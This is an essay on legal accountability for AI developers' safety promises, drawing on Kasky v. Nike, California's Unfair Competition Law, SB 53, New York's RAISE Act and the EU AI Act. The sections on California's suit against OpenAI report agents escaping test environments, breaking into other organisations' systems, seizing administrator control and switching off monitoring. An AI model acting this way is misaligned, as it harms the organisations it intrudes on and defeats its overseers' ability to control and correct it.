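A garment factory usually answers directly to a brand, which can move its orders elsewhere and can itself lose customers. An AI developer also has customers, but none has as much power over it as Nike has over a factory. An AI developer's employee who reports a skipped safety test to California's attorney general is relying on the state to act.

### Losing an order

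A brand can punish a factory for a violation by placing its next order elsewhere, without having to prove the violation in court. The threat is less useful when the brand urgently needs the goods, or when no other factory can make them at the same price.

Some of a brand's customers can threaten it in the same way. American universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, and many licences include a labour code. In 2009 Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras whose workers had formed a union. Students campaigned against the company, and nearly 100 universities ended or suspended their licences. That November Russell agreed to open a new factory, rehire 1,200 workers and stop opposing unions at its Honduran plants.

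The universities could pressure Russell because they could cancel their contracts and buy the same sweatshirt from many other companies. Students also knew which administrators to lobby. An ordinary shopper has much less power, since she rarely knows which factory made a shirt and the brand will not notice one lost sale.

### Customers, investors, partners and rivals

A bank or hospital that buys access to an AI model could write the developer's safety policy into its contract and leave if the developer broke it. Several developers sell similar models, so switching may not be very hard. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported break-ins during tests in 2026, so a customer would have had trouble choosing a safer supplier. Skipping a safety test also doesn't make the model less useful to the customer.

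Public examples of customers leaving over a broken safety policy are hard to find. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, but its main complaints were about OpenAI's political connections and its work with the Pentagon. Users can evidently organise a boycott when they are angry about something they understand, but it would be harder to do so over the wording of a threshold in a safety policy.

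Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins does not seem to have deterred investors either. The company's shares began trading less than four months later, and the market valued it at around $1.3 trillion. A stock market listing does give investors a new legal option, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. They would have to show that the misleading statement cost them money, which usually means waiting until the truth comes out and the share price falls.

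Cloud companies come closest to having a brand's leverage over a factory, because a developer cannot train or run its models without computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could make access to it conditional on safety. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three earn more when the developers grow. Microsoft also bypassed its joint safety board with OpenAI in India.

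Insurers sometimes make a company take precautions by refusing to cover it otherwise, but they may be unable to do this for the worst AI risks. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

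When one AI developer is careless, a rival can advertise its own caution, but it can also become less careful itself, which OpenAI's framework allows under certain conditions. Becoming less careful would not punish the first developer, just as a clothing brand that dropped its own labour standards would not punish a competitor that used child labour.

### What Nike said about its factories

Campaigners against sweatshops also tried the courts. In the best-known case, they attacked what Nike had told the public about its factories.

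In October 1996 the television programme *48 Hours* reported on the factories that made Nike's shoes. Over the next year, newspapers published accusations that Nike's suppliers in Asia paid less than the minimum wage, required illegal overtime and exposed workers to toxic chemicals. A leaked audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young described some of these problems at a factory in Vietnam.

Nike defended itself in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. The company said the workers were paid according to local law, earned on average double the local minimum wage, and received free meals and health care. It also commissioned a report based on an investigation by Andrew Young, a former American ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions. Nike publicised the report in full-page newspaper advertisements.

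Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike in 1998 for false advertising and unfair competition. He didn't claim that the company had harmed him. At the time, California's Unfair Competition Law let anyone sue on behalf of the public, and he only had to show that people were likely to be deceived. He wanted Nike to give up money it had gained through its statements and pay for a campaign correcting them.

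The trial court dismissed the case in 1999, and an appeals court agreed. Both held that Nike's statements were part of a public debate, so the constitutional right to free speech protected them almost completely. American law gives much less protection to commercial speech, such as advertising, and a state can ban it outright if it is false or misleading.

In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed the decision by four votes to three. Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion used three tests to decide whether a false advertising law could apply:

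- The speaker had to be engaged in commerce, and Nike sold shoes and clothes.
- The intended audience had to be mainly customers or people who could influence them. University athletic departments bought a lot of Nike's products, and one of its letters to a newspaper had encouraged shoppers to remember its record on factory conditions.
- The statements had to make factual claims about the speaker's products or business, and Nike had described how its shoes were made.

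The majority held companies to a higher standard when they describe their own business because a company can check those facts more easily than anyone else, and because its desire for profit will keep it talking even at the risk of a lawsuit. Nike's opinions about globalisation, or about how much responsibility American companies should take for foreign factories, remained fully protected.

Justice Ming Chin objected that Nike could be sued for an honest mistake about its factories, while its critics could make one without much legal risk. He argued that this handicapped one side of an important debate.

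### Why the factories counted as Nike's business

Nike did not own most of the factories it had described, but the court's majority treated the company's statements as being about its "own business operations". The majority reasoned that Nike's executives, employees or subcontractors probably knew about pay and working conditions, so the company could check them.

The court also recorded that Nike had taken responsibility, under a March 1993 agreement, for its subcontractors' compliance with local laws on pay, overtime, safety and the environment. The agreement made it harder for Nike to present the factories as somebody else's responsibility, though the court did not say that its decision depended on the agreement.

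A brand can be responsible for what it says about a supplier without being responsible for everything the supplier does. If Nike had said nothing about wages in Vietnam, Kasky would have had no false statement to sue over, even if the wages were illegal.

Workers who tried to enforce a supplier code directly did worse. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores*, employees of Walmart's suppliers in several countries argued that the company had promised to monitor their factories. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that Walmart's contracts gave it the right to inspect the factories but did not oblige it to do so or to protect the workers.

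### An unfinished case

Kasky had won only the right to continue his lawsuit. At that stage the California Supreme Court had to assume his allegations were true, and it stressed that nobody had yet established whether Nike's statements were false.

Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case in April 2003 and dismissed it two months later without deciding the free-speech question. Nike and Kasky settled in September, before any court had decided whether the company had misled anyone. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association for programmes such as factory monitoring and worker education. Its reported revenue in 1997 was $9.2 billion, or about $1.5 million every hour and a half.

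After the 2002 ruling, Nike withheld its next social responsibility report, citing the legal risk. The court's majority had expected a profitable company to keep speaking, and Nike eventually did, but for a while its customers learned less about its factories. Nike had an interest in showing that the ruling was harmful, so it may have withheld the report partly as a tactic.

In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 64, which stopped private plaintiffs from suing under the Unfair Competition Law unless they had lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Kasky could not have sued on the same basis after that. A customer might still be able to sue, because in 2011 the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks with an allegedly false "Made in U.S.A." label. Public prosecutors kept their power to sue without showing a loss of their own.

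### Applying the Nike tests to AI

An AI developer plainly meets the first test, because it sells access to its models. It is less clear whether its safety policy is aimed at buyers. Researchers and officials read these policies closely, but so do business customers, and a developer that mentions its policy in a sales presentation would have trouble denying that it wanted to reach buyers.

The third test would probably treat the safety policy differently from the system card. A developer that says in a system card that it tested a model for a certain ability is making a factual claim about its own work, much as Nike did about wages. A promise in a policy to run such tests next year isn't false merely because the company later changes its mind. A plaintiff might have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising it after dropping it. A developer's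 estimate of the chance of catastrophe is even less like a pay rate, which an accountant can check.

Proposition 64 creates another difficulty because it requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim could say that she lost money. Most of the people who might die in a pandemic caused by a stolen model have bought nothing from the developer and would have no loss to claim before the pandemic.

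In November 2026, four advocacy groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) brought a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking for a court order instead of damages. Under Proposition 64, the groups will have to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its staff to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

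Kasky accused Nike of making its factories sound better than they were. By contrast, the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint largely treats the developers' own warnings as true and cites them as evidence that the companies should stop. A developer that speaks frankly about catastrophe may therefore give its opponents more to quote than one that says little about the danger.

### California against OpenAI

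State officials began to act before the advocacy groups did. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on 24 August, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

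California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes this as the first suit by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The suit rests partly on the law Kasky used, and because Bonta is a public prosecutor, Proposition 64's limits on private suits do not apply to him.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It says OpenAI had assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and in one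 attack lost administrator-level control of important internal systems to its own agents.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's later admission, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control.

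The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that harm or endanger a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value. This claim would work just as well against a developer that had never published a safety policy. If he wins on nuisance alone, the court will have punished OpenAI for dangerous testing and may never need to decide whether the company broke a promise.

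In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", but those paragraphs don't mention the Preparedness Framework or SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as an unfair practice, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. But as the state introduces it, the case is mainly about OpenAI's public assurances and how it ran its tests, and it resembles *Kasky* more than an audit of the company's framework.

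### What California wants

Bonta is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to IBTimes UK, the state seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

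The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the state proved 80 violations and both defendants paid for each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Californian courts can also count misleading statements by how widely a company spread them. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the count came to roughly 240,000 violations, and in 2022 an appeal court left the company with a penalty of about $302 million. If a court found that one million Californians had each received a misleading statement from OpenAI, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, though a judge could impose much less.

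A court order might matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to seal its test environments properly or have someone outside the company check them, and could punish the company if it disobeyed. Unlike a promise in a safety policy, which OpenAI can rewrite on its own, the order could change only with the court's permission.

OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out, and pointed to the reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Other developers did report similar incidents, but that is a weak defence if OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate. The defence would be stronger if nobody in the industry knew how to contain such models, although a judge might then ask why OpenAI was testing them.

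California Attorney General Bonta disputes the claim that OpenAI cooperated. His office served a subpoena in September and, according to the Los Angeles Times, complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The office says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for some redactions, such as protecting organisations whose weaknesses had not yet been fixed.

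Neither claim has been proved, and no court had ruled on either when the state filed the suit. Six days later, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter.

California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this interest. Governments in countries that depend on garment exports have a similar interest, and it has often made them slow to enforce their labour laws.

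### How SB 53 makes a policy binding

SB 53 offers a more direct way to punish a large developer for breaking its own rules, because the law requires the developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of internal deployment.

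The law does not set the thresholds or the required strength of the safeguards. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine breaks the law, while one that promises two and runs both complies, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first to promise less.

A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

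Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. In the invented example of an eight-week delay costing $1.6 billion, a developer certain to be caught and fined the maximum would lose 0.06 per cent of what it had saved by skipping the delay. The state would have to prove 1,600 violations before the fines matched the cost of the delay, or 16,000 if the chance of being caught were 10 per cent. The fine alone will not outweigh savings that large, but a public finding that the company broke the law could still lose it customers, embarrass its directors and help other people who want to sue.

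A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but does not require the state's approval. A company that skips a promised test and then deletes the promise has still broken the law, but one that deletes the promise first can skip the test legally and explain the change up to 30 days later. A public explanation is better than a silent change, but nobody can reject the explanation for being unconvincing.

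The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed another weakness. OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, so it could argue that critics had misunderstood the rule. Under an ordinary safety law, the company would have to argue about words that legislators chose.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

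The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, close to the cost of the eight-week delay. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

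The Commission's powers are for enforcing the AI Act, so they don't automatically cover promises in a company's policy. But developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act, and the code's safety chapter commits them to adopt and follow a framework. The Commission can therefore examine whether a signatory follows the framework it wrote.

| Law | Who can sue or fine | What has to be shown | Largest financial penalty |
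|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, public suit | Attorney general and some other public prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 for each violation, besides repayment |
| Unfair Competition Law, private suit | A person or group that lost money or property | The same, and the loss | Repayment, but no fine |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | For example, a breach of the company's own framework | $1 million for each violation |
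| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | A breach of the Act's duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act's duties for general-purpose models | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Free speech and compulsory disclosure

American developers may challenge disclosure laws with arguments like Nike's. But *Kasky* was about whether Nike could be punished for false statements it had chosen to make, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to disclose information, which raises a different constitutional problem.

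American courts generally let a state require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial settings, such as the contents of a food packet. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company state an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In December 2025, xAI sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing, among other things, that it forced the company to speak.

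A developer could say that its view of catastrophic risk is also a controversial opinion. California could answer that it is asking for facts about tests and safeguards, and that the developer may hold any view. This argument is strongest for incident reports and lists of completed tests, and weaker for a company's explanation of what level of risk is acceptable. Even if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, a developer could still face a suit like Kasky's for a false claim it made voluntarily to attract customers.

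### Is a promise about oneself easier to enforce?

A broken promise is arguably easier to punish when an AI developer made it, because the developer controls the work the promise covers. OpenAI runs its own laboratory, employs the people who make the decisions and has its headquarters in San Francisco, where a judge can order it to change. A Californian judge has little power over a factory owner in Vietnam. Walmart could escape liability by pointing to the limits of its promise to monitor other firms, but a developer that promised to test its own model cannot say that testing was a supplier's job.

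This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the court in *Kasky* attributed knowledge of the factories to Nike and treated its statements about them as statements about its own business. Brands can also accept direct liability. Under the Bangladesh Accord, unions took two clothing brands to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers repair dangerous factories on time. Both cases settled, and one brand agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The unions could enforce a promise about other companies' buildings because the brands had signed a contract with them that provided for arbitration.

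A supplier also answers to a customer that can punish it directly, and an AI developer has no equivalent enforcer for its safety policy. Nike can reduce a factory's orders on reasonable suspicion, whereas California Attorney General Rob Bonta has to persuade a judge, which may take years. Nike often chooses not to use this power, and commercial convenience is a poor guide to when it should. Still, a factory manager has good reason to fear losing Nike's orders as soon as next season.

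The developer's main protection is that outsiders can't easily get the evidence. Kasky could draw on newspaper investigations and a leaked audit, and workers could have testified about their pay. Bonta needs OpenAI's logs and internal messages. Unlike outside critics, he can demand them through a lawsuit, though OpenAI's lawyers will argue with the state over those records if the case reaches that stage.
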